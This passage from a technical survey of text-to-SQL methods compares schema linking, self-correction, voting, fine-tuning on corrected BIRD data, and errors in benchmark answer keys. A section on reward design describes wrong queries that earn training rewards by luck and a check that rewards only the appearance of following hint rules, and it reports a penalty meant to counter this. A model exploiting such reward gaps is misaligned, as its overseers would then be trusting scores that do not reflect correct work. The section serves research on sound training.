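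Whether a system should also cut the schema down before the model writes SQL is a matter of dispute. Hou, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *NL2SQLBench*, make the case for doing so. They scored the linking step of seven prompted systems on BIRD's development set with DeepSeek-V3. Precision and recall here compare the selected columns with those in the gold query. Four of the systems show the trade-off:

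| System | Column precision | Column recall | Tokens per question for linking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAC-SQL | 15.8 | 98.7 | 3,179 |
| TA-SQL | 82.5 | 90.8 | 4,249 |
| DIN-SQL | 89.1 | 88.8 | 7,360 |
| CHESS | 89.8 | 88.0 | 307,894 |

A schema linker that prunes aggressively also drops about a tenth of the columns the query needs. CHESS did so too, even though it used far more tokens.

Hou and colleagues then gave some of the systems a gold schema, containing only what the gold query uses. C3's accuracy rose from 37.9% to 45.6%, and TA-SQL's from 59.7% to 69.1%. Hou and colleagues conclude that linking remains essential. But a gold schema is better than anything a linker can produce, and it reveals part of the answer, because a model that sees five columns instead of fifty can write far fewer wrong queries. TA-SQL's 9.4-point gain is best read as the most it could gain from perfect linking.

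Beskorovainyi tested two actual linkers on the same questions. The lexical linker keeps a table if any word in its name or column names occurs in the question or hint. If nothing matches, it keeps everything. The table shows how many of the 1,534 answers it changed from wrong to right, and from right to wrong:

| Model | Full schema | Lexical linking | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
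| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 42.6 | 43.5 | 93 | 80 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 52.0 | 49.9 | 55 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 54.9 | 53.7 | 48 | 66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.1 | 34.8 | 63 | 99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.7 | 50.5 | 37 | 102 |

Only the loss for Llama 3.3 70B was statistically significant after correcting for the study's 30 comparisons, and no model gained significantly. The second linker compares the meaning of the question with each table's description and keeps the six closest tables. It kept every needed table for 91.7% of questions, compared with 87.2% for the lexical linker. With Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, it still scored 0.4 points below the full schema, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

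These results are compatible with Hou and colleagues'. Linking corrected dozens of answers, and a perfect linker would have kept those gains without the losses. Real linkers make mistakes, and a model can often ignore an extra table but can't recover from a missing one. Linking also has little to remove on BIRD, where Beskorovainyi's full prompts averaged about 370 tokens and five of the eleven databases have at most six tables.

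The full schema of a large company database may not fit in a prompt. *DecoSearch* (2026) selects tables and then columns, which shortens the prompt by up to tenfold on large databases. *ProSPy* (2026) splits the schema into batches that fit, has a language model remove irrelevant tables from each, and repeats this on the remaining tables. It deliberately gives up some recall, on the grounds that irrelevant tables mislead the later steps.

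*EviLink* (2026) criticizes many linkers for assuming that only one query is correct. Monthly revenue, for instance, might come from a table of orders or a monthly summary. A linker that chooses one source discards tables needed for the other query, so *EviLink* works out what several plausible queries would require. An agent such as GRASP instead avoids the problem by searching again when its first choice fails.

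*AttnLink* (2026) selects tables and columns with less computation by converting the model's attention into a relevance score for each one in a single pass, without generating any text. It reports better SQL on BIRD, Spider and the SQLite part of Spider 2.0. However, the method trains the model to attend to the right tables and columns, so its gains are not evidence about untuned models.

### Combining what the model has found

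A model with the right tables can still join them badly. "How many Greek cities are in the database?" needs only one of the two Olympics tables:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM cities WHERE country = 'Greece';
```

The result is 1. An untuned model might add a join that the question doesn't call for:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM games JOIN cities ON games.city_id = cities.city_id
WHERE cities.country = 'Greece';
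```

The result is now 2, because Athens hosted twice and the join produces one row for each Games. Zheng and colleagues sort failures into three groups, the first of which is unnecessary joins and subqueries.

Failures are usually queries like this, which run without an error message. In Hou and colleagues' tests on BIRD with DeepSeek-V3, 31% to 50% of the systems' first queries ran but returned the wrong result, and only 3% to 12% failed to run. Typical faults were a wrong join path, a missing table in the middle of a join, a wrong filter, a mistake in grouping or totals, and missing or extra columns in the output. Some of these, such as an extra column, may be errors only by the benchmark's conventions.

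Combining facts without a query is even harder. In Dai and colleagues' test, GPT-4 had every necessary triple in its prompt, yet its accuracy fell from 75.5% on one-hop questions to 23.0% on two-hop ones. Two independent hops at the one-hop accuracy would give 57%. When GPT-5-mini only had to name the relations and a program followed them through MetaQA's graph, its F1 was as high on three hops as on one. The models and benchmarks differ, but these results are consistent with models being better at planning a chain of lookups than at carrying one out over a long list.

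Calculation involves the same choice. To find the average number of nations in the five-row Olympics table, a model working in text has to copy five numbers, add them up to 647 and divide by 5, and each extra row adds another chance of error. `SELECT AVG(nations)` returns 129.4 and works just as well on a million rows. But the query fails if the cells contain entries such as "204 nations", which a model working in text can read easily.

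These advantages roughly cancel out on small tables, since ProgramTab's generated code beat a good plain prompt on only one of two benchmarks. Code matters more for long tables and databases.

### How much self-correction and voting recover

Beskorovainyi's study is the most careful test of what simple aids add to an untuned model on BIRD. Beskorovainyi ran every model on the whole development set with the same sparse zero-shot prompt, which included BIRD's hints. Self-correction runs the model's query and, if it fails, gives the model the error message and lets it try again, up to twice.

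| Model | One attempt | With self-correction | Gain from repairs alone | Queries that failed to run, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 42.6 | 46.5 | 2.3 | 326, 175 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 52.0 | 53.5 | 1.6 | 147, 55 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 54.9 | 56.2 | 1.7 | 116, 24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.1 | 41.1 | 3.7 | 393, 201 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.7 | 55.7 | 1.4 | 80, 17 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 23.7 | 27.1 | 3.5 | 632, 361 |
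| CodeLlama 13B | 26.3 | 30.6 | 4.4 | 621, 377 |

Model size made more difference than self-correction. Qwen2.5-Coder gained 9.4 points from 7 to 14 billion parameters, but only 2.9 more from 14 to 32 billion. The 32-billion-parameter model also ran on different hardware and software, so those 2.9 points may not come from its size.

The column for repairs alone counts only questions on which a failed query became a correct one. It is a better measure than the difference between the two scores, because those come from separate runs and models don't answer identically each time. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, almost half of the apparent 3.9-point gain came from questions that needed no repair. Across all the setups that Beskorovainyi tried, including those with linking, repairs added 1.2 to 3.7 points for the Qwen and Llama models. With repairs, the models used 1.1 to 1.5 times as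 many tokens. The gain might have been larger if the repair prompt had included BIRD's hints.

Self-correction offers limited gains because it depends on error messages. After repairs, 95% of the remaining wrong answers from the largest Qwen model came from queries that ran without errors. Better models gain less because they write fewer queries that fail to run.

Voting doesn't depend on error messages, but it had almost no net effect in Beskorovainyi's test. Compared with self-correction alone, it fixed 13 wrong answers but made 14 right answers wrong. Voting removes random errors, but if a model misreads a question the same way each time, the wrong answer wins the vote.

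Hou and colleagues found that the correct query is often among the candidates but is not selected. They measured Pass@k, which is how often at least one of the first $k$ candidates is correct. The systems' final accuracy was below even Pass@5, although some of them generated 20 candidates. In one version of CHESS, the last step corrected 15.2% of the wrong queries and 47.5% of those that failed to run, which alone would have raised accuracy by 6.9 points. Accuracy rose by only 1.4 points, from 62.9% to 64.3%, so the step must also have replaced correct queries with wrong ones on about 5.5% of questions. On ScienceBenchmark, the accuracy of another system, GSR, fell from 40.5% to 30.4% after its revisions.

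The scoring method can affect results as much as the aids do. In the first version of the study, Beskorovainyi's scoring program counted repeated rows, which BIRD's official program ignores. For example, if a question asks which Greek cities have hosted the Games and a query returns Athens twice where the gold query returns it once, only the official program marks the answer correct. Switching to the official comparison raised the scores of the 20 affected runs by 3.6 to 5.5 points, about as much as the largest gains from self-correction.

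Other faults lowered scores just as much. One provider's service dropped spaces next to digits, turning `LIMIT 1` into `LIMIT1`, and fixing this raised scores by about 3 points. An apparent 13-point drop from running a model at lower numerical precision disappeared once Beskorovainyi found that a length limit had cut off a third of the responses.

Improving the content of the prompt probably closes more of the gap with tuned models than any of these aids. Beskorovainyi's sparse prompt is the most likely reason Qwen2.5-Coder 32B trailed the tuned Arctic model by 15.6 points in that test. Snowflake and Databricks both found a gap of about 6 points between the same untuned model and their tuned ones. Self-correction would probably recover less than 1.7 of those 6 points, since a model with a fuller description of the database should write fewer queries that fail to run.

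## What training examples teach that a prompt does not

Snowflake's and Databricks' tuned models beat the same models untuned by 6 points, and better search, repairs and voting recover only a small part of that gap. The training examples may account for the rest, because a model can learn both skills and habits from them. A skill, such as noticing that a join has repeated some rows, helps on any database. A habit, such as reporting a share as a percentage instead of a fraction, raises the score only when the gold queries do the same, and can do harm elsewhere. Accuracy on the benchmark's own questions reflects both, so separating their effects requires tests on other data or on corrected answers.

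### How closely the training queries match the test

Rafiei, Heisler and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Align with My Task?*, tried to predict whether tuning on one dataset would help a model on another. They compare only the structure of the queries. From each query they remove the names of tables and columns and the values, which leaves a template. For example, the query for the last Games in Greece

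```sql
SELECT MAX(year) FROM olympics WHERE country = 'Greece'
```

becomes

```
SELECT MAX ( ) FROM WHERE =
```

Long queries rarely have the same template. Only 32% of the distinct templates in BIRD's development set also occur in its training set. Rafiei and colleagues therefore split the templates into n-grams, runs of up to 15 consecutive tokens such as `FROM WHERE =`. They discard runs that contain no SQL keyword or leave a parenthesis open, and count how often each remaining run occurs.

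If $P(i)$ is the share of n-gram $i$ in the target queries and $Q(i)$ is its share in another set of queries, the KL divergence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P(i)\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

measures how badly the second set matches the first. It is zero when they match perfectly. An n-gram that makes up 10% of the target but only 5% of the other set adds 0.1 × log 2, or 0.07. The KL-alignment score turns the divergence into a number that is 1 for a perfect match:

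$$A_{\mathrm{KL}}(P,Q)=\exp\left(-\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)}{c}\right).$$

The constant $c$ sets the lowest score to $1/e$, about 0.37. Finally, the alignment ratio compares the training set with the queries that the untuned model already writes for the target questions:

$$\mathrm{AR}=\frac{A_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{target},\ \text{training set})}{A_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{target},\ \text{untuned model's queries})}.$$

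A ratio above 1 means the training queries look more like the target than the model's own queries do, so tuning should help. If the ratio is below 1, tuning should move the model away from the target. The choice of $c$ changes the size of the ratio but not whether it is above or below 1.

BIRD's training set scores 0.74 for alignment with BIRD's development set. CodeLlama 7B, a Meta model from 2023, scores 0.49 without tuning, so its ratio is 0.74/0.49, or 1.5. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B scores 0.66 without tuning, which gives a ratio of 1.1. The table shows the ratios for tuning on BIRD's training set with three targets, and how much each model's alignment with the target changed after tuning. Gretel is a synthetic dataset with 100,000 training questions.

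| Model | BIRD: ratio | BIRD: change | Spider: ratio | Spider: change | Gretel: ratio | Gretel: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 1.51 | +0.14 | 0.84 | +0.23 | 0.62 | −0.22 |
| Qwen2 7B | 1.21 | +0.05 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.62 | −0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 1.12 | +0.01 | 0.80 | +0.04 | 0.58 | 0.00 |

Tuning on BIRD made the two older models write queries that look like BIRD's, even for Gretel's questions. CodeLlama 7B reproduced 23% of Gretel's templates before the tuning and 2% afterwards, the same share as BIRD's training set contains.

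The ratio is clearly wrong for CodeLlama 7B on Spider, where it predicts a loss but the model's alignment rose from 0.58 to 0.81. BIRD's training queries score only 0.49 against Spider, so the model can't have reached 0.81 just by copying their structures. However, CodeLlama 13B's alignment with Spider fell by 0.17, so some of these changes may be noise.

### Does a better match raise accuracy?

For the older models, the alignment ratio was moderately correlated with the change in execution accuracy after tuning (0.62 for CodeLlama and 0.54 for Qwen2). Based on the squared correlations, the ratio accounts for about 38% and 29% of the variation in those changes.

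For Qwen2.5-Coder, the correlation was 0.03, and accuracy changed by less than 1% whichever dataset it trained on. The ratios predicted a gain from BIRD (1.1) and a loss from Gretel (0.58), but neither appeared. The large Gemini models in Solanki and colleagues' study were just as insensitive to training on gold queries. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B could still improve, since training on OmniSQL's 2.5 million synthetic examples raised its BIRD score by 13 points, but it learned little from imitating the 9,428 queries in BIRD's training set.

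Even the correlation for the older models may overstate how much a good match helps. Among untuned models, the correlations between accuracy and alignment with the gold queries are above 0.9, presumably because a model that answers correctly writes queries that look like the gold ones. Weak models therefore tend to have high alignment ratios, and they have the most room to improve anyway.

The ratio may still help a company choose between training sets for an older or smaller model. Rafiei and colleagues recomputed the alignment scores from two queries per BIRD database and 1% of Gretel's test set, and got broadly the same pattern as with the full data. A company could take such a sample from its own query logs.

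### Habits that break correct queries

Rafiei and colleagues also looked at what changed in the queries themselves. They took questions from Gretel that a model had answered correctly before it trained on BIRD and incorrectly afterwards, and counted how often certain patterns occurred:

| Pattern | Example | Qwen2 7B, before and after | CodeLlama 7B, before and after | In BIRD's training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
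| Total listed after another column | `SELECT region, SUM(amount)` | 129, 13 | 120, 72 | 35 |
| Total listed first | `SELECT SUM(amount)` | 63, 209 | 55, 95 | 1,168 |
| Count of all rows | `COUNT(*)` | 109, 49 | 141, 0 | 371 |
| Count of one column | `COUNT(id)` | 75, 119 | 61, 242 | 2,861 |

When asked for the total investment in each region, a tuned model is more likely to return the amounts without the regions. That output is of little use, but leaving out columns that the question doesn't strictly ask for is often the right choice on BIRD. The change from `COUNT(*)` to `COUNT(id)` matters less, because the results differ only when some rows have no `id`, which `COUNT(id)` skips.

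These counts come only from questions that the models answered correctly before tuning and incorrectly after it, so they exaggerate how much the models changed overall. Imitation of the training examples doesn't explain every change. Qwen2 7B's use of `UNION`, which merges the results of two queries, rose from 2 to 23, although BIRD's training set contains it only 22 times.

### Training on wrong answers

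Some of the patterns in BIRD's training data are mistakes. *ReViSQL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) checked about 2,500 of the training questions and found at least one error in 61.1% of them. The gold query was wrong in 52.1%, the question was flawed in 26.2%, and the hint was wrong in 18.2%. One question asks how many male users have posted a tweet with over 1,000 likes. Its gold query looked for tweets with more than 10 likes and counted tweets instead of users.

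A language model reviewed each question, but SQL experts did most of the checking and correcting. When the model reported an error, it was right 90.6% of the time, but it found only 24.5% of the errors. One expert examined each question before reading the model's report, and a second expert checked the correction. The second reviewers rejected 16.2% of the first corrections. A corrected query also had to return a non-empty result that differed from the original query's, which excluded purely stylistic changes. The final set has 2,462 examples.

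The most instructive mistake involves `DISTINCT`, the SQL keyword that removes repeats. To answer "How many cities have hosted the Games?" from the two Olympics tables, a model might write:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(cities.city)
FROM games JOIN cities ON games.city_id = cities.city_id;
```

The result is 5, because Athens appears twice. `COUNT(DISTINCT cities.city)` gives the right answer, 4. BIRD's training queries often leave out `DISTINCT` where they need it, and a model trained on them does the same. In one test, a model trained on the uncorrected data used `DISTINCT` properly in only 5 of the 30 questions that required it. These omissions lose points once the test answers are corrected, and they give users wrong numbers.

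### The same model before and after

The first version of *ReViSQL*, from March 2026, tuned two Qwen3 models by reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 for a matching result, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a response in an invalid format. Training on the corrected examples instead of the original ones raised single-answer accuracy by 8.2 to 13.9 points.

The larger tuned model, with 235 billion parameters, scored 93.2% on an expert-corrected set of 498 BIRD questions, while the best pipeline built around GPT-5.2 scored 83.3%. The tuned model's score came from choosing among many candidate queries per question, but in the revised version of the paper it beat the best pipeline by 4.4 points even with a single answer per question. Zhu, Jin and colleagues call 93.2% human-level because data engineers and students scored 92.96%, but those people took BIRD's original test, with its uncorrected answers.

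The revised version gives a much cleaner measure of what training adds. It compares Kimi K2.6, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, before and after tuning, with one answer per question. The table combines its results with scores from Thinking Machines. The first column shows scores after experts corrected only the gold queries, and the second shows scores after they also corrected the questions and hints.

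| Kimi K2.6 | Gold queries corrected | Everything corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 81.3 | 84.9 |
| Tuned on BIRD's original training set, with modified rewards | 74.3 | 79.9 |
| Tuned on the corrected examples | 88.6 | 90.0 |
| Tuned on the corrected examples, with modified rewards | 91.4 | 93.8 |

The untuned and fully tuned models differ by 10.1 points in the first column and 8.9 in the second. Both got the same prompt, including instructions to restate each hint and check the query against it, and both could run trial queries, so the difference is due to training. Plain GPT-5.2 did no better than untuned Kimi. With equal numbers of attempts, the tuned model beat GPT-5.2 by at least 12.7 points, which puts GPT-5.2 at about 80% or lower. The strongest untuned models of 2026 scored around 85%, about 6 points behind a single answer from the tuned model. Voting among 16 answers widened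 the tuned model's lead. Even with voting, it cost only 12–15% as much as those models, according to Thinking Machines.

Tuning on the original training set made Kimi 5 to 7 points worse than no tuning, although that set is 3.8 times as large. Snowflake and Databricks trained on mostly the same data and gained 6 points, but they tested on questions with uncorrected answers, so some of that gain may have come from learning BIRD's mistakes. The mistakes probably don't explain all of it, because their starting model was weaker than Kimi and had more to learn.

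These results also show that Rafiei and colleagues' alignment ratio can be high when training queries resemble incorrect target queries. The corrected queries contain about three times as many subqueries as the originals, partly because a query needs a subquery to return all tied rows. By this measure, the original training set would probably match BIRD's uncorrected development set better and look like the better choice.

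### Rewards that catch lucky answers

Even after the examples are corrected, a wrong query can earn a reward if it happens to return the right result, like the query about Athens in the first section that passed as an answer about Greece. Zhu, Jin and colleagues used VeriEQL to measure how often this happens. The program searches for a small made-up database on which two queries give different results. Two rows per table are enough to show that the Athens query is wrong, since one row can be Athens and the other Thessaloniki.

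In a trial run with Kimi, VeriEQL rejected 32.8% of the queries that had earned a reward for a correct result, and the share did not fall during training. One rewarded query was supposed to find a customer's average spending per order but averaged item prices instead. It gave the right number only because each of that customer's orders contained a single item. The 32.8% may be somewhat too high, because VeriEQL's made-up databases can include combinations of values that would never occur in the real one.

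The modified reward takes these cases into account:

$$R=\rho-0.1\,v,\qquad
\rho=\begin{cases}
0 & \text{if the result is wrong}\\
0.8 & \text{if the result is right but VeriEQL rejects the query}\\
1 & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}$$

Here $v$ is the number of rules about hints that the model broke. One rule requires the model to restate each hint early as a condition on the query, and the other requires it to check the finished query against every hint. A lucky query loses only 0.2 because VeriEQL makes mistakes and can't handle every kind of SQL.

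Without the rules, 8 of 33 failures in a small check came from ignoring a hint, even though the prompt told the model to use all the information in the hints. For example, a hint defined "sodium-free" as a sodium value of 0, but the model looked for values below 5, which is the limit in milligrams per serving under US food-labelling regulations. With the penalties in place, ignored hints caused only 1 of 23 failures. The training program checks only that the model writes out the two steps, not that it does them properly, so the improvement is larger than one might expect.

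The modified rewards added 2.8 points in one column of the table and 3.8 in the other. Correcting the examples mattered more.

### Is the gain skill or a new set of habits?

The same four researchers corrected the training examples and the final version of the test questions, looking for the same kinds of error in both. They had to make many judgement calls, such as whether to return tied rows or skip missing values. A model trained on their corrections may learn their preferences along with better SQL, and both would raise its score on the corrected test.

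Tests on Spider 2.0 are better evidence of skill, because other people wrote its answers. Zhu, Jin and colleagues ran the tuned 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the 135 questions that use SQLite, with one attempt each:

| System | Corrected BIRD questions | Spider 2.0, SQLite part |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, tuned on corrected examples | 87.3 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, tuned on original examples | 71.3 | 25.2 |
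| OpenSearch, a pipeline around GPT-5.2 | 82.9 | 34.1 |
| CSC-SQL, a pipeline around a tuned 32-billion-parameter model | 71.1 | 10.4 |

The model trained on corrected examples answered 16 more Spider 2.0 questions than the one trained on the originals. Since Spider 2.0 has harder queries and its own answer key, most of that difference is probably skill. The advantage over untuned models is much less certain, because OpenSearch was only four questions behind and the comparison does not include an untuned Qwen3-235B. CSC-SQL lost far more accuracy than the others on the unfamiliar databases, as one would expect if its model relied heavily on habits.

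Even good training does not remove every habit. In one example from the first version of *ReViSQL*, the question called for an exact match, but the tuned model used `LIKE` in 93.8% of its answers. `city = 'Athens'` finds only cells that contain exactly "Athens", whereas `city LIKE '%Athens%'` would also find "New Athens". `LIKE` is a sensible choice when the data is messy, and the model's mistake was to use it regardless of the question. Leaving out `DISTINCT`, by contrast, gives a wrong count on any database with repeated rows.

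Voting can't remove such a habit, since nearly all the candidates share it. Zhu, Jin and colleagues therefore brought back the untuned model, which writes worse SQL but reads questions more literally and had not picked up the habit. It discarded candidates that conflicted with explicit conditions in the question, and the system then voted among the rest.

Some questions have more than one reasonable reading, and training doesn't fully solve this either. Zhu, Jin and colleagues examined 64 failures of the tuned Kimi model and judged that 44 of them followed a defensible reading that differed from the gold query's. In one, the gold query accepted only posts whose sole tag was "humor", while the model's query also accepted posts with other tags. In another, the model's query returned a lap time as ordinary text, while the gold query returned it in milliseconds. General skill would not tell a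 model which version the benchmark accepts. The other 20 failures were real mistakes, and 12 of those came from not handling the data as required, usually by leaving out a filter such as one that excludes rows without a school name.

### Putting the lessons in the prompt

A team can also use training data without changing a model's weights. The simplest way is to put solved questions in the prompt, but a few fixed examples do little to change how a model writes SQL. Rafiei and colleagues gave untuned models three examples, two of which had the same template as some target queries, and average alignment rose only from 0.61 to 0.63. Examples work better when they resemble the question being asked, as GRASP's results on Freebase showed.

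Gao, Chen and Sun (2025), in *Utilizing Training Data to Improve LLM Reasoning for Tabular Understanding*, went further and put lessons from a model's own mistakes into the prompt. Their method, LRTab, works on table questions:

1. The model answers about 3,000 training questions from each benchmark, and can run Python code if it wants to.
2. For each wrong answer, the same model sees the correct answer and writes a short piece of advice that would have prevented the mistake. One piece of advice is to avoid Python for dates in inconsistent formats and to work them out by reasoning.
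3. The model tries the question again with the advice in its prompt. LRTab keeps the advice only if the new answer is correct.
4. For a new question, a search model finds the most similar training tables and questions, and a small trained model picks the most useful pieces of advice to add to the prompt.

Gao and colleagues first tried having the model correct its reasoning. The corrected versions kept referring to the answer the model had just seen, which made them useless as examples.

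They then compared what different additions to the prompt were worth, without the small trained model in step 4:

| Added to the prompt | WikiTableQuestions, GPT-4o-mini | WikiTableQuestions, GPT-4o | TabFact, GPT-4o-mini | TabFact, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.9 | 76.3 | 87.0 | 92.2 |
| Random lessons | 73.2 | 76.5 | 87.2 | 92.2 |
| Lessons from similar tables | 75.8 | 78.0 | 89.3 | 93.3 |
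| A worked example | 74.4 | 78.1 | 83.4 | 93.2 |
| Lessons and a worked example | 72.5 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 93.8 |

Lessons from similar tables added 1 to 2 points in all four columns, and random lessons added nothing. The lessons therefore seem to help only with particular kinds of table rather than with tables in general. Gao and colleagues warn of overfitting when the new questions come from a different field. Worked examples are longer than lessons and hurt the smaller model on TabFact, where adding both lowered its score by 8.7 points.

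With GPT-4o, the full LRTab method scored 80.0% on WikiTableQuestions, 10.9 points above CABINET, the best fine-tuned table model. Only about 4 of those points came from LRTab's lessons, since GPT-4o scored 76.3% without them. With GPT-4o-mini, LRTab scored 76.8%, only 0.8 points above ProgramTab, which used the same model with a few worked examples. Running LRTab over the training and test questions cost about $3,200 in OpenAI fees, even without fine-tuning.

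Text-to-SQL researchers have tried similar methods. *PaVeRL-SQL* (2025) compares two systems on the SQLite part of Spider 2.0. One learns from written feedback ("verbal reinforcement learning") and beat the previous best result by 7.4%. The other uses reinforcement learning to change the weights of OmniSQL's 7-billion-parameter model and beat the same result by 1.4%. The second system's small model may have held it back, so the comparison doesn't show that written feedback works better than training.

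Fine-tuning and retrieval also work together. *ReSQL* describes a system that fine-tunes a model on analyses of its own errors and retrieves relevant corrections for each new question. The paper reports accuracy on Spider and BIRD competitive with that of much larger models such as GPT-4.

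## Wrong answer keys and memorised test questions

A benchmark score measures how often a model agrees with the answer key, so errors in the key can account for part of the gap between two models. Training on BIRD's uncorrected queries made Kimi K2.6 worse at SQL. If BIRD's test queries contain similar mistakes, a model that has learned them gets credit for wrong answers, and fine-tuning looks more useful than it is. Memorisation can make fine-tuning look less useful than it is. Most benchmarks' questions and gold queries are on the internet, and if a large general-purpose model read them during its general training, its zero-shot score partly measures recall.

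### Errors in the gold queries

Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, checked two sets of questions. BIRD Mini-Dev is a selection of 500 questions from BIRD's development set, two of which are duplicates. The other set consists of the 121 questions with public gold queries in Spider 2.0-Snow, a version of Spider 2.0 that runs on Snowflake's database system. The audit had three steps:

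1. An agent built on OpenAI's o3 model received the question, the hint, the schema and the gold query. It ran a series of test queries on the database and reported any error or ambiguity it found.
2. Two of the researchers independently checked every reported error, and all four discussed the cases on which the two disagreed.
3. The researchers looked for the same mistakes in other questions about the same databases. For BIRD, they also included errors that the company Arcwise had found earlier.

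They found at least one error in 263 of the 498 BIRD questions (52.8%) and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions (62.8%). Human checks rejected 46 of the agent's 274 reports on BIRD, and the agent missed 23 of the 161 errors on Arcwise's list.

Jin and colleagues sorted the errors into four types. A question can have errors of more than one type, so the counts add up to more than the totals above.

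| Type of error | Example | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't match the question | The question excludes the boundary values, but the query uses `BETWEEN`, which includes them | 77 | 37 |
| The query misreads the data or schema | A query about schools lacks the filter that separates schools from districts | 152 | 44 |
| The outside knowledge is wrong | A hint treats "grades 1 through 12" as the same as "K-12" | 28 | 9 |
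| The question is ambiguous | Two tables have a diagnosis column, and "doctor's diagnosis" could mean either | 78 | 18 |

The K-12 question asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 to 12. The gold query follows the hint and sorts the schools by K-12 enrolment, which in American usage includes kindergarten, so a school with a large kindergarten could rank first. A model that correctly excludes kindergarten could be marked wrong.

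A gold answer can be badly wrong when its query misreads the data. One BIRD question is "What percentage of cards without power are in French?" Of the 31,053 such cards in the database, 14,892 have a French version, or 48%. The gold query gives 13% because it joins the cards to a table of translations and counts every row, so a card with translations into several languages counts several times in the total.

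These error rates overstate how many scores are wrong. Jin and colleagues count an ambiguous question as an error even if the gold query follows a sensible reading, and a faulty query can still return the right result.

### Did tuned systems lose more from the corrections?

To measure the effect on scores, Jin and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from BIRD's development set and corrected 48 of them. They changed the gold query in 41 cases, the question in 19 and the hint in 17. For six questions they also edited the database, so that a wrong query would no longer return the right result by luck. They then ran the 16 systems from the BIRD leaderboard whose published code they could get to work. For the average system, the corrections changed the verdict on 24 of the 100 questions, 16 from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong.

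The changes ranged from −7% to +31% relative to the original scores. The table shows the four systems with a fine-tuned SQL writer, four of the other twelve, and the averages for both groups.

| System | Language model | Original key | Only gold queries corrected | Everything corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL | Qwen2.5-Coder, tuned | 67 | 70 | 74 |
| OmniSQL | 32 billion parameters, tuned | 60 | 71 | 69 |
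| DTS-SQL | DeepSeek 7B, tuned | 60 | 58 | 56 |
| CodeS-15B | 15 billion parameters, tuned | 56 | 58 | 52 |
| Average of the four tuned systems | | 60.8 | 64.3 | 62.8 |
| CHESS | GPT-4o | 62 | 80 | 81 |
| GenaSQL | GPT-4o | 64 | 75 | 81 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | GPT-4o | 71 | 71 | 69 |
| Contextual-SQL | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 73 | 69 | 71 |
| Average of the twelve untuned systems | | 62.9 | 72.4 | 73.1 |

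The untuned systems gained 10.2 points on average and the tuned ones 2.0, so the untuned systems' lead grew from 2 points to 10. Most of the difference in gains remains when only the gold queries change, so clearer questions and hints don't explain most of it. The original key therefore made fine-tuning look better than it was.

It is hard to say how much better the untuned systems do. The two oldest tuned models, DTS-SQL and CodeS-15B, lost 4 points each, while CSC-SQL and OmniSQL gained 7 and 9, nearly as much as the untuned average. Ten of the twelve untuned systems use GPT-4o, which is stronger than the base model of any of the four tuned systems, and a stronger model may be right more often when the answer key is wrong. Contextual-SQL is hard to classify because an untuned model writes its SQL but a trained model chooses among the candidate queries. Its score fell by 2 points.

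On two questions, the gold query left `DISTINCT` out of a count that needed it. CodeS-15B made the same mistake and got the points, while CHESS wrote the query correctly and got none. Both results reversed after Jin and colleagues corrected the gold queries. Errors involving `DISTINCT` account for five of the twelve questions on which CHESS gained a point solely because of their corrections.

The corrections also reshuffled the ranking. MAC-SQL rose from 14th to 5th, and GSR fell from 4th to 13th. Jin and colleagues measure the agreement between two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. If $d_i$ is the difference between system $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of systems, then, apart from a small adjustment for ties,

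$$r_s=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The squared differences between the rankings before and after correction add up to 461, so $r_s = 1 - 2766/4080 = 0.32$. The ranking on the 100 questions before correction had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, so the sample was not unusual. However, ten of the 16 original scores lay between 56 and 62, so small changes in score could cause some of the reshuffling. CHESS's rank is the most secure, since it came first under all four versions of the corrections that Jin and colleagues tried.

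### BIRD's own revision

BIRD's maintainers published a revised development set on 6 November 2025. According to their notes to BIRD-SQL (2025), a team led by five doctoral researchers worked with industry engineers and master's students to review every question. They reworded ambiguous questions, shortened and corrected the hints, and repaired gold queries. The maintainers think some ambiguity is unavoidable in natural language, and they plan a test in which a model can ask for clarification.

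They also scored 16 untuned models on the revised set. Gemini 3 Pro did best with 69.0%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 66.6% and GPT-5.1 with 64.0%. Because they adapted Snowflake's prompt, their scores for Qwen2.5-Coder are roughly comparable with Snowflake's on the old version:

| Qwen2.5-Coder, untuned | Original development set | Revised development set |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 50.9 | 49.2 |
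| 14 billion parameters | 61.5 | 57.0 |
| 32 billion parameters | 64.5 | 61.0 |

All three scores fell. Under Jin and colleagues' corrections, however, Alpha-SQL, a pipeline built on the same untuned 32-billion-parameter model, gained 13 points. Their sample is small, a pipeline is not directly comparable to a single prompt, and Beskorovainyi found that the scoring program alone can shift results by a few points. Still, the same model seems to score quite differently under answer keys corrected by two careful groups of reviewers. A corrected key depends on the judgements of the people who corrected it, including for the verified questions on which the ReViSQL model led.

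### Answer keys for knowledge graphs

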